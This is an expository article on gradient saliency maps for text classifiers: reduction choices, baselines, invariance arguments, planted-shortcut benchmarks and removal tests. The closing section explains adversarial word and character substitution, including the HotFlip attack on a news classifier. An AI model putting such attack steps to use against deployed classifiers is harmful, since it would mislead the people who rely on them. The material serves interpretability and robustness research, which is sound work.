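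The output being explained need not be tied to a particular answer. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compare the logit of a chosen word, the whole distribution over possible next words, and the model's confidence, which they define as the length of its final internal vector, in *Jacobian Scopes*. In each case, the score is the L2 length of a gradient. In one example from Llama-3.2-1B, the scores for the "liberal" logit highlighted the input word "Columbia", and those for the "conservative" logit highlighted "the South".

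A plain gradient map for the whole output distribution would be blank. The usual measure of change in a distribution, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero for every token. *Jacobian Scopes* instead uses the divergence's curvature to find the direction in the final internal vector that changes the distribution fastest, then takes the gradient of the vector's component in that direction. For a classifier with two logits, this is the direction of the logit difference, so the map ranks tokens in the same order as the map for the logit difference. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ.

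### Baselines, paths and noise

The gradient at the input can miss a word whose effect has levelled off. Suppose *f*(*x*) = min(*x*, 1) and the word has the one-dimensional embedding *x* = 3. The gradient and gradient times input are both zero, even though the word accounts for the whole output of 1 relative to a baseline of *x* = 0.

Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline *r* to the input *e*. The score for token *i* is

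IGᵢ = (*e*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ *g*ᵢ(*r* + α(*e* − *r*)) dα

Here *e* and *r* are the embeddings of the whole text and of its baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Software approximates the integral with a limited number of points, such as the 20 that Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues used for comparison. The scores add up to *f*(*e*) − *f*(*r*), a property called completeness. In the example above, a baseline of 0 gives the word a score of 1, a baseline of 2 gives it a score of 0, and a baseline of −1 gives it a score of 2.

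When words interact, the baseline also determines how much credit each one gets. Suppose *f* = *ab*, where *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 represent two words that matter only in combination, so the output is 6.

| Method | Score for *a* | Score for *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | 1.5 | 4.5 |
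| Gradient times input, with *a* held constant | 0 | 6 |

The function is zero at both baselines, so the integrated gradients add up to 6 in each case. But *a* and *b* get equal credit with one baseline, while *b* gets three times as much as *a* with the other.

The last row involves a different choice, about which parts of the network the backward pass holds constant. Attention multiplies a weight by a value, much as the example here multiplies *a* by *b*. Arras and colleagues prove that layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to gradient times input when the backward pass holds certain quantities constant, including the attention weights. A newer variant, AttnLRP, gives each factor half of the product, so *a* and *b* would each get 3. Both methods change the map without changing the classifier's output.

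For text, the baseline is often the zero vector or the embedding of a padding or mask token. A classifier may well favour one class at the zero vector, although Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe a baseline as representing the absence of information. GradientSHAP draws baselines at random from a set, adds noise to the input, and averages gradients taken at random points on the lines between the baselines and the noisy input. It therefore doesn't rely on a single baseline, but the user still has to choose the set.

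SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients, which makes the map less erratic. It needs no baseline, but the user must choose the amount of noise, the number of copies, and whether to average the gradients before or after taking their lengths. If a token's gradients in two copies are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the average vector has length 0, but the average length is 1.

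Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients and SmoothGrad out of their comparison for this reason. Users normally have no correct map to tune such settings against, and each extra point or noisy copy requires another backward pass.

### Words, pieces and markers

People want scores for words, but BERT often splits a word into several tokens, whose scores must then be combined. Suppose it splits "unputdownable" into "un", "put", "down" and "able", with gradient magnitudes of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4. Another word in the review, "gripping", is a single token with a magnitude of 0.7. The sum for "unputdownable" is 1.6, well above "gripping". The mean is 0.4 and the maximum, which Chiang and Lee use, is 0.5, so both rank "gripping" first.

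These rules also set different limits on how far the pieces can move. Under the sum, each piece can move a distance of 1, and under the mean, a quarter of that. Under the maximum, only one piece can move. If all four pieces share a total Euclidean distance of 1, the score is the square root of the sum of the squares, 0.81, and "unputdownable" stays ahead. Arras and colleagues chose L1 and squared L2 because sums over pieces make sense for them. With either one, adding up the pieces' scores gives the same result as treating their gradients as one long vector. A plain sum of lengths favours words with many pieces, which tend to be rare words because vocabularies tend to keep common words whole. The mean instead dilutes the score of a single decisive piece.

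Combining the scores of a repeated word raises a similar problem. Dhaubhadel and colleagues wanted one score for each word in a report, so they added the scores of all its occurrences. With signed scores, an occurrence that supports a class can cancel one that opposes it. They considered adding absolute values instead, but found that a word's scores within one report usually had the same sign.

The markers that models add to a text get gradients too. Transformers often attend heavily to the first tokens of a text, whatever they are, a tendency known as an attention sink. *Jacobian Scopes* attributes some inflated scores early in a text to this tendency. In the five Llama-3.2-1B examples that Arras and colleagues display, the decomposition method ALTI-Logit gave high importance to both the beginning-of-text marker and the verb's subject. Leaving markers out of a map doesn't change how the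 words rank, but it changes their shares of the total. In the running example, adding a marker with an L1 score of 4.7 would halve every word's share.

Other forms of rescaling can exaggerate small differences. Nourbakhsh and colleagues rescale scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. In the running example, this turns the L2 scores into 1 for "not", 0.84 for "plot" and 0 for "dull". A reader would conclude that "dull" doesn't matter, although its gradient is 87% as long as that of "not".

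### Before or after normalisation

BERT adds position and segment vectors to each token's embedding, then normalises the sum by subtracting the mean of its entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying learned scales and offsets. Researchers can take the gradient with respect to the vector before or after this normalisation, and the two gradients can differ drastically.

Adding the same amount to every entry of a token's vector also raises the average by that amount, so the normalised vector stays the same. The entries of the gradient with respect to the unnormalised vector therefore sum to zero. Averaging these entries gives zero for every token in every text, so any ranking of tokens by that average is due to rounding error.

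Apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, scaling the vector that enters the normalisation doesn't change the result either, so gradient times input is also zero if "input" means that whole vector. If it means the token's embedding alone, the score is the negative of what the same method would assign to the token's position and segment vectors combined, though readers would take it for the word's contribution.

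L1 and L2 scores remain usable before normalisation, but the chain rule divides each token's gradient by the standard deviation of that token's vector. If two tokens have standard deviations of 0.5 and 1 and their gradients are equally long after normalisation, the first token's gradient may be twice as long as the second's before normalisation. The exact ratio also depends on the parts of the gradients that normalisation removes.

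These results depend on the architecture. In GPT-2 and Llama, the token's original vector also bypasses the normalisation, so the cancellations don't occur. Layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers avoids the cancellations by treating the normalisation's standard deviation as a constant in the backward pass.

### Re-coding the embeddings

All of these choices might be a matter of convenience if one option were right and the rest were approximations. An argument from invariance suggests otherwise. It has four premises:

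1. A text reaches the classifier only as rows of its embedding table, together with markers and positions.
2. One can replace every row *e* with *Ae* + *b*, where *A* is an invertible matrix and *b* a fixed vector, and adjust the start of the network to undo the change. The classifier then gives the same output for every text.
3. This re-coding turns each gradient *g* into (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*g*, which generally changes the gradients' lengths and can change their order.
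4. A canonical map of what a classifier relies on must be the same for two classifiers that give the same output for every text.

It follows that no map based on gradient lengths is canonical.

For example, doubling the first coordinate of every embedding halves the first entry of every gradient, because a move of 1 along the new axis is equivalent to a move of 0.5 along the old one. The gradients become (0.65, 0) for "not", (−0.45, 0.9) for "plot" and (0.4, 0.8) for "dull", with lengths of 0.65, 1.01 and 0.89. The L2 order changes from "not, plot, dull" to "plot, dull, not", although the classifier's output is the same for every text.

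If the network starts by multiplying embeddings by a weight matrix *W*, replacing *W* with *WA*⁻¹ and adjusting the offsets compensates for the change. BERT normalises the embeddings first, so it would need an extra matrix before the normalisation, which makes the network slightly larger but leaves its outputs the same.

The doubling does not change gradient times input. The embedding of "dull" becomes (2, 0.5), and its score is still 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. In general, the embedding is multiplied by *A* and the gradient by *A*⁻¹, and the two factors cancel in the dot product. However, shifting the origin by adding *b* to every embedding leaves the gradients unchanged but adds *g*ᵢ · *b* to each score.

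Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues made this point about images in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017). They shifted a network's inputs by a constant and adjusted its first-layer biases to compensate. The original and adjusted networks had identical outputs and gradients, but gradient times input produced different maps for them. Integrated gradients also produced different maps unless the baseline shifted with the inputs.

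For a single text, the choice of origin can determine the whole map. A shift in BERT has 768 entries. If the text has fewer tokens than that and their gradients are linearly independent, one can solve a set of linear equations for a shift that gives the tokens any chosen scores. The same shift would also affect the maps of other texts, so one could not control them all at once.

Dhaubhadel and colleagues encountered this issue in practice with their pathology classifier. Their embedding space had its origin at the first word in the dictionary, which they considered arbitrary, so they subtracted the average of all the embeddings before taking the dot product. If "not", "plot" and "dull" were the entire vocabulary, the average would be (0.33, 0.83), and subtracting it would change their scores from −1.30, 0 and 1.20 to −1.73, −0.45 and 0.27. "Plot", which previously scored zero, would then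 have a larger absolute score than "dull".

After this correction, the score no longer depends on the coordinates, because the average moves with the embeddings under any invertible affine map. The same is true of any other reference point that moves with them, such as the embedding of the mask token. The scores differ in which re-codings they survive:

| Score | Re-codings that never change it |
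|---|---|
| L2 | Rotations, reflections and shifts |
| L1 | Swapping or flipping axes, and shifts |
| Mean | Swapping axes, and shifts |
| Length of the elementwise product | Rescaling, swapping or flipping axes |
| Gradient times input | Every invertible linear map |
| Gradient times the difference from a moving reference point | Every invertible affine map |
| Integrated gradients from a moving baseline | Every invertible affine map |

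The argument counts against lengths and uncorrected gradient times input, but as the last two rows show, some scores pass the test. Even a length can pass if its unit of measurement comes from the vocabulary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the embedding table, √(*g*ᵀΣ*g*) is the same after any invertible affine re-coding. It is the standard deviation of the first-order change in the output when a word drawn at random from the vocabulary replaces the token. But many such scores exist. An average or covariance that counts every vocabulary entry once gives rare words as much weight as common ones, and weighting by frequency would produce a different map that also passes.

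A stronger version of the argument affects these scores too. The classifier only receives rows of a finite embedding table, so its outputs on text don't determine how it behaves between those rows. One could add to the output a smooth function that is zero for every possible text up to the classifier's maximum length but has any chosen slope at those points. This would change the gradients without changing any decision. Integrated gradients would still add up to the same total if the added function were also zero at the baseline, but the split between words could change. The argument shows that a classifier's gradients depend on more than what it does with text. It doesn't show that the gradients of a real classifier are meaningless, because nobody would expect ordinary training to produce such a function.

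### Axioms, training and purpose

Defenders of a particular map can appeal to axioms, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan did when they introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Nourbakhsh and colleagues summarise the method's two principles. Sensitivity requires that a feature responsible for a change in output relative to the baseline get a nonzero score. Implementation invariance requires that the scores depend only on the function the network computes, not on how the network computes it. Plain gradients fail sensitivity. For example, min(*x*, 1) rises from 0 at a baseline of *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 2, but its gradient at *x* = 2 is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that, among methods that integrate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, only the one that uses a straight path always gives equal scores to two features that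 are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both the input and the baseline.

This is an advantage over gradient lengths, but it doesn't determine a single map for a text. The theorem takes the baseline as given, and changing the baseline in the *ab* example changed the split from 3 and 3 to 1.5 and 4.5. The theorem also covers scores for embedding coordinates, which someone still has to combine into a score for each token. Adding them up preserves completeness, but taking their Euclidean length, as Nourbakhsh and colleagues do, does not. Finally, implementation invariance compares networks on all vectors, including those between the rows of the embedding table. Two classifiers that agree on every text but differ between the rows therefore count as different functions, and the axiom allows them to have different maps.

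Other axioms lead to other methods. SHAP, which also has strong axioms, uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. For *f* = *a*²*b*, with *a* = *b* = 1 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives two thirds of the credit to *a* and one third to *b*, because *a* enters the product twice. The Shapley value gives each half, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Both methods are complete, but they use different definitions of a fair division.

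Axioms also offer no guarantee that a map will help its reader predict what the model will do. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved this for a large family of methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For sufficiently rich classes of models, any method that is complete and linear, such as integrated gradients or SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at certain questions about how the output responds to changes in the input. (A linear method's map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps.)

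A model with a single input helps show why. Completeness fixes the input's score at *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r*), however the function behaves just beyond *x*, so a score of 1 doesn't indicate whether the output rises or falls when *x* increases slightly. The theorems concern the worst case over a class of models, so they don't show that integrated gradients fails on any particular trained classifier. They also don't cover gradient magnitude, which doesn't satisfy completeness. But they do undermine the idea that satisfying the axioms is enough to make a map informative.

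Another defence denies that classifiers with the same outputs must have the same map. It holds that the coordinates training produced are the natural ones, and that a re-coded network is a different network. This has some merit. Training often starts with random embeddings that favour no direction, and a common penalty on large weights depends on their Euclidean length, so distance in the trained space is not arbitrary. The gradient also correctly describes how this particular network responds to small moves in its own embedding space. Someone studying the network's internal workings may not care about an equivalent one.

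But training doesn't favour Euclidean geometry consistently. The Adam optimizer adjusts the step size for each coordinate separately, so even rotating the coordinates would change how training proceeds. More importantly, fixing the coordinates would still leave more than one possible map. All five orders in the first table came from the same embeddings and gradients, in the same coordinates. The trained coordinates don't determine whether to use L1 or L2, whether to multiply by the embedding, or how to score a word with four pieces.

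The most convincing reply is that the purpose determines the choice of map. Huang and colleagues wanted to train a classifier to focus on particular words, so they needed a score that took little compute and that they could differentiate with respect to the model's weights. The L1 norm of the plain gradient met both requirements. Dhaubhadel and colleagues needed signed scores for about 13,000 long reports. Gradient times input took one or two seconds per report, while LIME took several minutes. LIME repeatedly removes random words, and it needed about 50,000 altered copies of each report to give stable results. A researcher who wants to know how much noise in the embeddings can affect the output has good reason to use the L2 norm if the noise has a Euclidean bound.

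Choosing a map according to its purpose means giving up the claim that any one map is canonical, and it works only when the purpose is specific. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then testing the model on it directly, since running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can outperform elaborate attribution methods. For example, someone who wants to know what happens when a word is removed can delete it and rerun the model. Showing which words the model relied on is too vague a goal to determine which map to use until someone defines what counts as relying on a word.

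## Which maps find the words a model relies on

To rank saliency methods, researchers need to know which words the classifier relied on, and with ordinary text they don't. For *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on data in which invented tokens determined the label. They checked that the classifiers had learned the rule, then counted how often each method put those tokens at the top of its map.

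In one example, BERT classified a sentence from a film review. The L2 norm of the gradient gave the token "eastwood" the highest score, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who wanted to know whether the model linked people's names with a verdict couldn't tell which map to believe. Some of the conflict may be superficial, because the lowest score from a signed method is usually the most negative one. The scores from the gradient norm, gradient times input and LIME may all indicate that "eastwood" had a strong effect, with the latter two also indicating that it counted against the predicted class.

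### Planting the evidence

Bastings and colleagues built each test in four steps:

1. Take a real dataset and invent tokens, such as #0 and #1, that occur nowhere in it.
2. Copy some of the texts, insert the invented tokens at random positions, and set each copy's label by a fixed rule, whatever the text says. The copies make the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
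4. Test both on new texts that all contain the planted tokens.

The classifiers trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7%, so they had learned the rule. The others scored 50%, no better than chance, so nothing else in the texts predicts the label. Learning the rule lowered the first group's accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points, averaged over the rules.

In the simplest of the three rules, a single token decides the label. In the second, #0 or #1 decides it, but only if another planted token is also present. In the third, #0 and #1 both appear, and whichever comes first decides the label. For the two-token rules, the researchers also inserted lone planted tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither token predicted the label by itself.

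They applied each rule to three datasets: SST-2, film reviews of about 20 tokens; IMDB, film reviews about ten times as long; and Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. This gave nine tests each for BERT and an LSTM.

The main measure is precision at *k*, the share of the *k* highest-scoring tokens that are planted, averaged over the test texts. Here *k* is the number of planted tokens that the rule uses. If a map ranks #0 first and #1 fortieth, the precision at 2 for that text is 0.5. A second measure, the rank, is the position of the lowest-ranked planted token, which is 40 in this example.

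### Different winners for BERT and the LSTM

This table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three datasets. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline of mask tokens for BERT and unknown-word tokens for the LSTM. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 length | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.29–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
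| Mean | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

On BERT, the gradient's length clearly works best, and L1 and L2 do equally well. The only result below 0.96 came from the long IMDB reviews, with the rule that requires a second token to be present. Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 length for checking whether a simple combination of tokens could decide a BERT classifier's answer.

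On the LSTM, gradient times input found the planted token every time in the single-token tests, while the gradient's L1 and L2 lengths scored close to 0.5 on all six two-token tests. The lengths also did badly on single tokens in the Wikipedia comments, scoring 0.29 for L1 and 0.37 for L2, although the planted token's average rank there was 2, so they missed it narrowly. On IMDB reviews, the precision of gradient times input dropped from 1.00 with the single-token rule to 0.35 with the two-token context rule. The average rank under the context rule was 212 in texts of about 240 tokens, so one of the two tokens usually ranked near the bottom.

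The ranks also help explain why the mean and gradient times input fail on BERT. With one planted token in an IMDB review, a random order gives an average rank of 120. The mean put the token first in about 40% of reviews, yet its average rank was over 130, worse than random, so the token must have come near the bottom in most of the other reviews. Its score was extreme but often had the wrong sign. Gradient times input shows the same pattern, with a precision of 0.59 and an average rank of 106. Taking the absolute value of gradient times input might have worked much better, but the researchers didn't test it.

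The normalisation that BERT applies to its embeddings may be responsible. If the researchers took the gradients before that step, the mean and gradient times input were both close to zero, so their signs carried little information. Each gradient on the path from a zero baseline would also be a multiple of the gradient at the input, so integrated gradients would rank the tokens in the same order as gradient times input. Consistent with this, the two methods had the same precision in all nine BERT tests with a zero baseline, and using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made no difference.

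Bastings and colleagues suggest a different reason why lengths work better on BERT than on the LSTM, though they didn't test this one either. BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, may make its gradients less noisy.

A method's settings could matter as much as the choice of method. For single tokens in IMDB reviews, integrated gradients on BERT scored 0.99 with a mask-token baseline and 0.28 with a padding-token baseline. Taking gradients of probabilities instead of logits made little difference to the other gradient methods, but for integrated gradients with the mask baseline it cut the single-token score on Wikipedia comments from about 0.7 to under 0.3. The gradient of the probability *p* is the gradient of the logit times *p*(1 − *p*), a factor that varies along the path from the baseline to the input.

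All these figures come from a single training run per model, so small differences between them mean little, but a gap as wide as 0.99 against 0.41 is unlikely to be chance. The authors also point out that they tested only English texts with two classes, two architectures and a few kinds of shortcut, and that models of another size or depth might behave differently.

### Human judgement and grammar

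A saliency map is faithful if it reflects what the model uses, and plausible if it highlights what people expect. Planted tokens test faithfulness directly because they provide a ground truth. Other comparisons have used substitutes for this ground truth and have had different results.

*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) summarizes *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) as finding that gradient-based methods agreed best with human assessment of transformers and best identified the tokens whose removal did the most damage. But gradient-based methods scored anywhere from 0.10 to 1.00 on planted tokens in BERT, so this finding doesn't settle which reduction to use.

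How a gradient is reduced to one score per token can decide whether a map finds the words a model relies on. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the mean of the gradient, citing Atanasova's study, and found planted single tokens in SST-2 only 12 to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues blame the mean for this low rate, but in their own test the mean found over 40% of such tokens, so something else probably contributed.

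Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, tested saliency maps against grammatical agreement. Their models predict the next word of a text such as "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", where the verb should be "are" to agree with "companies", but the singular "Europe" might lead a model to predict "is". If the model predicts a plural verb, the map passes when the highest-scoring plural noun outscores the highest-scoring singular one. If the model wrongly predicts a singular verb, a singular noun must score highest. Other tests used the gender of pronouns in the same way.

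On number agreement in real text, gradient times input passed 55% of the tests for a transformer, barely more than chance. Integrated gradients passed 73% and SmoothGrad 84%. In an appendix's results for the LSTM, the length of the plain gradient passed more tests than gradient times input on all four datasets, with 68% against 45% on number agreement in real text. For the transformer, gradient times input did better on three of the four. The pattern was reversed with planted tokens, where the length did better for BERT and gradient times input did better for the LSTM.

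The design of the test accounts for some of this. As Ding and Koehn observe, a noun that pulls the model towards the other verb form should get a negative score, but a gradient's length can't be negative. A sensitive model can have long gradients at both nouns. In the planted-token tests, no other word reliably pulls against the rule, so the missing sign matters less.

They also ran two tests of faithfulness that don't require anyone to say which words matter. In one, they replaced nouns with others of the same gender, such as "nun" with "woman" and "son" with "boy", and measured the correlation between the maps before and after. In the other, they compared each model's maps with those of a smaller model trained to imitate it. SmoothGrad raised the correlation in the noun test from 0.55 to 0.78 for the transformer, but lowered it from 0.57 to 0.18 for a QRNN, another kind of network. A method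 can therefore look more plausible without being more consistent. Consistency by itself is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since a map that scored words only by position would pass the noun test perfectly.

### Removing words

The most common test of faithfulness deletes or masks the highest-scoring words and measures how the output changes. Crothers and colleagues study a version that replaces tokens with the unknown-word token, one at a time in order of saliency, until the predicted class changes. If the class changes after 30% of the tokens are replaced, the text's fidelity score is 0.7. If the class never changes, the text gets the lowest possible score.

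In one paper, a sentiment classifier rated "The beautiful images and solemn words" as positive with 99.1% confidence. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", the saliency map's three highest-ranked words, lowered the confidence to 71.7%, but masking two more words raised it to 94.8%. The map would still get the lowest score, even though the words it picked were sensible.

Deletion has similar problems. When Crothers and colleagues deleted words from the same phrase until only "words" was left, the classifier labeled it positive with 94.6% confidence. They also cite *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), in which Feng, Wallace and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word from a text, leaving words that meant nothing to human readers. If a classifier can label such remnants with very high confidence, that confidence is poor evidence of what it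 used in the full text.

Masked texts are unlike anything in the training data. Crothers and colleagues measured this by comparing the network's internal vectors for masked and unmasked texts. In reviews averaging 12 tokens, masking two salient tokens moved the vectors far from those of ordinary reviews. Masking two tokens had less effect on Wikipedia comments, which averaged 97 tokens. But changing a comment's predicted class required masking an average of 70% of its tokens for BERT and 88% for RoBERTa. These averages count a comment whose class never changed as 100%.

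RoBERTa and BERT were about equally accurate, but removing words never changed RoBERTa's answer on 86% of the comments, against 9% for BERT. Most of the comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment is very unlikely to make it toxic. RoBERTa's low fidelity score may therefore reflect the classifier's robustness more than the quality of its maps.

Masking a word can itself be an adversarial attack. One news classifier labeled a headline about a recall vote in Venezuela as world news. Replacing "vote" with "election" changed the label to business news, and so did replacing it with the unknown-word token. Neither replacement changed the correct class, so the classifier was wrong both times. A fidelity score counts the error caused by masking as evidence of a good explanation.

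Crothers and colleagues conclude that masking tests shouldn't be used to compare how interpretable different models are, but still accept the tests for comparing maps of the same model. Even then, a map could score better because removing the tokens it highlights confuses the model, whether or not the model relied on their meaning. The paper's fidelity scores also depend on one kind of map, integrated gradients from a zero baseline. That method did badly on BERT in the planted-token tests, so poor maps may explain some of the low scores.

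### Larger models

Two newer comparisons include larger models, though neither tests text classifiers or uses planted tokens. In 2025, Arras and colleagues tested maps of verb agreement on more than 28,000 Wikipedia sentences, each with at least one misleading noun between the subject and the verb. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. "Length" gives the better result from L1 and squared L2, and AttnLRP is the newer variant of layer-wise relevance propagation.

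| Model | Random | Length | Gradient times input | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 8.0% | 77.5% | 29.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-2 small | 27.7% | 59.2% | 26.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.1% | 28.3% | 36.5% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.1% | 27.5% | 37.7% | 88.5% |

On BERT, the length again beats gradient times input by a wide margin, but on Llama it does worse than gradient times input and is hardly better than chance. Gradient times input did no better than chance on GPT-2, where normalisation doesn't cancel the score as it can in BERT, so cancellation can't be the only reason this method fails. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ so much between model families. Their test assumes that a model uses the subject to choose the right verb form, which is reasonable for models that are right over 90% of the time but isn't certain for every sentence.

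*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu et al., 2026) reports a removal test on six models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with about 1 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German. The test replaced the top 5, 10 and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and combined the resulting falls in the log probability of the correct word into one score. The L2 length of the target logit's gradient came out ahead in six of the twelve pairings of model and dataset, including all four with Llama. Gradient times input came out ahead in the other six, including all four with Qwen. The paper describes gradient times input as an elementwise product, so its version may not be the signed dot product that the other studies used.

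The gradient's length generally did better when computed from the model's confidence or its whole distribution over next words than from the logit of the correct word. In 10 of the 12 pairings, the best of these lengths beat both gradient times input and integrated gradients by a statistically significant margin.

The two studies report different results for the length on the same Llama models. In the verb test, it performed close to random on Llama-3.2-1B. In the removal test with passages, it scored 1.30 on that model, against 0.26 for removing tokens at random. The studies use different tasks and different measures of success. Ranking an attention sink at the start of a text highly doesn't improve a map's score in the verb test, but it may in a removal test, because zeroing that token could disrupt the network.

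Two quite different tests suggest that the gradient's length is better than gradient times input at finding the words BERT relies on, but these results give no reason to expect the same ranking on newer models.

### Ordinary words

If a method misses a planted token that alone decides the label, it is a poor choice for finding subtler cues in the same model. Finding planted tokens is weaker evidence that a method will work on ordinary text, because those tokens decide the label and nothing else in the text helps. In a real review, the evidence may be spread over a dozen words, several of which repeat the same point, and there may be no correct pair of words to rank highest. Even a map with a perfect score doesn't show the rule the model follows. For the ordered pair, the map highlights #0 and #1 but not the fact that their order matters.

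Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, looked for a naturally occurring shortcut. At least 12% of IMDB reviews contain a rating such as "3 out of 10", which reveals the review's sentiment, and earlier research had shown that BERT-like classifiers exploit these ratings. The researchers took 2,500 reviews that a BERT classifier had labeled negative, 245 of which contained ratings. They kept the L2 scores of the five highest-scoring tokens in each review and clustered reviews with similar scores.

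In one of the five groups, 98% of the reviews had ratings, but the group contained only half of the 245 reviews with ratings. When Ebert and colleagues applied the method to planted pairs of tokens, one group contained all 227 planted texts and no others. For BERT, a group of reviews with high scores on the same odd tokens therefore suggests a shortcut, but a map without such tokens doesn't rule one out.

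Most of the reviews that the group missed had no digits, or only one, among their five highest-scoring tokens. The map may have given the ratings low scores even though the classifier relied on them, or the classifier may have relied on other words in those reviews. The saliency scores can't show which. Changing a rating from 3 to 8 and rerunning the classifier would show whether the rating affected the output for that review. Unlike masking the rating, this would keep the text similar to the reviews in the training data.

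## From a salient word to a damaging replacement

If "not" ranks highest in the saliency map for "plot not dull", the classifier's output would respond strongly to moving that word's embedding in the right direction. But to change a real text, an attacker has to replace the word with another, and the constraints may permit only a few replacements. The attacker can't tell from the gradient magnitude whether any of them would change the classifier's answer, because there may be no permitted word in the direction of the gradient.

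### Estimating the effect of a swap

The gradient does contain enough information to estimate the effect of a particular substitute. Replacing token *i* with the word *v* moves the embedding from *e*ᵢ to *e*ᵥ. Putting that move into the first-order expansion gives the replacement estimate:

change in *f* ≈ *g*ᵢ · (*e*ᵥ − *e*ᵢ)

Suppose the attacker wants to lower *f*, the score for "negative review", and each word has one permitted substitute:

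| Swap | Substitute's embedding | Move | Gradient magnitude | Replacement estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not → never | (−1, 1.4) | (0, 0.4) | 1.30 | 0 |
| plot → story | (1.1, 1.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 1.27 | 0 |
| dull → slow | (0.5, 0.25) | (−0.5, −0.25) | 1.13 | −0.6 |

"Dull" has the smallest gradient magnitude but the only useful replacement, "slow". "Never" differs from "not" only in the second coordinate, which doesn't affect the output at that position. Replacing "plot" with "story" is a move at right angles to the gradient. Replacing "dull" with "slow" is a move almost directly against the gradient. To first order, it lowers *f* by 0.6, and the most that any move of that length could lower it is 0.63. A different list of substitutes could reverse the result. For example, a synonym of "not" at (−1.5, 1) would have an estimate of −0.65.

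The estimate is the difference between *g*ᵢ · *e*ᵥ, which depends on the incoming word, and *g*ᵢ · *e*ᵢ, which is the gradient-times-input score of the word already there. A saliency map scores only the outgoing word, but the incoming one can matter more. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks on a news classifier kept using the same words in different places. Inserting "online", for example, repeatedly made the classifier label business stories as technology.

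Unlike the gradient's length, the replacement estimate survives any affine re-coding of the embeddings. If every embedding *e* becomes *Ae* + *b*, the shift *b* cancels in the difference between two embeddings, and *A* cancels in the dot product, as it does for gradient times input:

*g*ᵢᵀ*A*⁻¹*A*(*e*ᵥ − *e*ᵢ) = *g*ᵢ · (*e*ᵥ − *e*ᵢ)

Doubling the first coordinate reordered the L2 map, but it leaves the estimate at −0.6. The gradient at "dull" becomes (0.4, 0.8), and the move to "slow" becomes (−1, −0.25).

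The estimate still depends on the classifier's slopes between the rows of the embedding table, and the classifier's outputs on text don't determine those slopes. The true effect of a swap depends only on the outputs, and one forward pass on the altered text measures it. A replacement estimate can therefore be checked against a correct answer, unlike a saliency score.

### HotFlip

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, built an attack around this estimate. Their main victim was a news classifier that reads characters rather than words. The attack works as follows:

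1. Write each character as a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every symbol in the alphabet, with a 1 for the symbol that is present and 0 for the rest.
2. Run the classifier forward and backward once to get the derivative of the loss *J* with respect to every entry, including the zeros.
3. Score the flip of a character from *a* to *b* as the derivative for *b* minus the derivative for *a*.
4. Make the flip with the highest score, and repeat on the new text until the class changes or the budget of edits runs out.

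The score in step 3 is the replacement estimate written in different notation. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table selects one row. By the chain rule, the derivative for *b* is therefore *g*ᵢ · *e*_b, where *g*ᵢ is now the gradient of the loss. Subtracting the derivative for *a* gives *g*ᵢ · (*e*_b − *e*_a). The attacker wants this difference to be large because a higher loss means a worse classification.

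HotFlip scores all possible character flips after one forward and one backward pass. Trying every flip would take 13,800 forward passes for a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) uses HotFlip to illustrate how closely adversarial examples are related to explanations based on input features.

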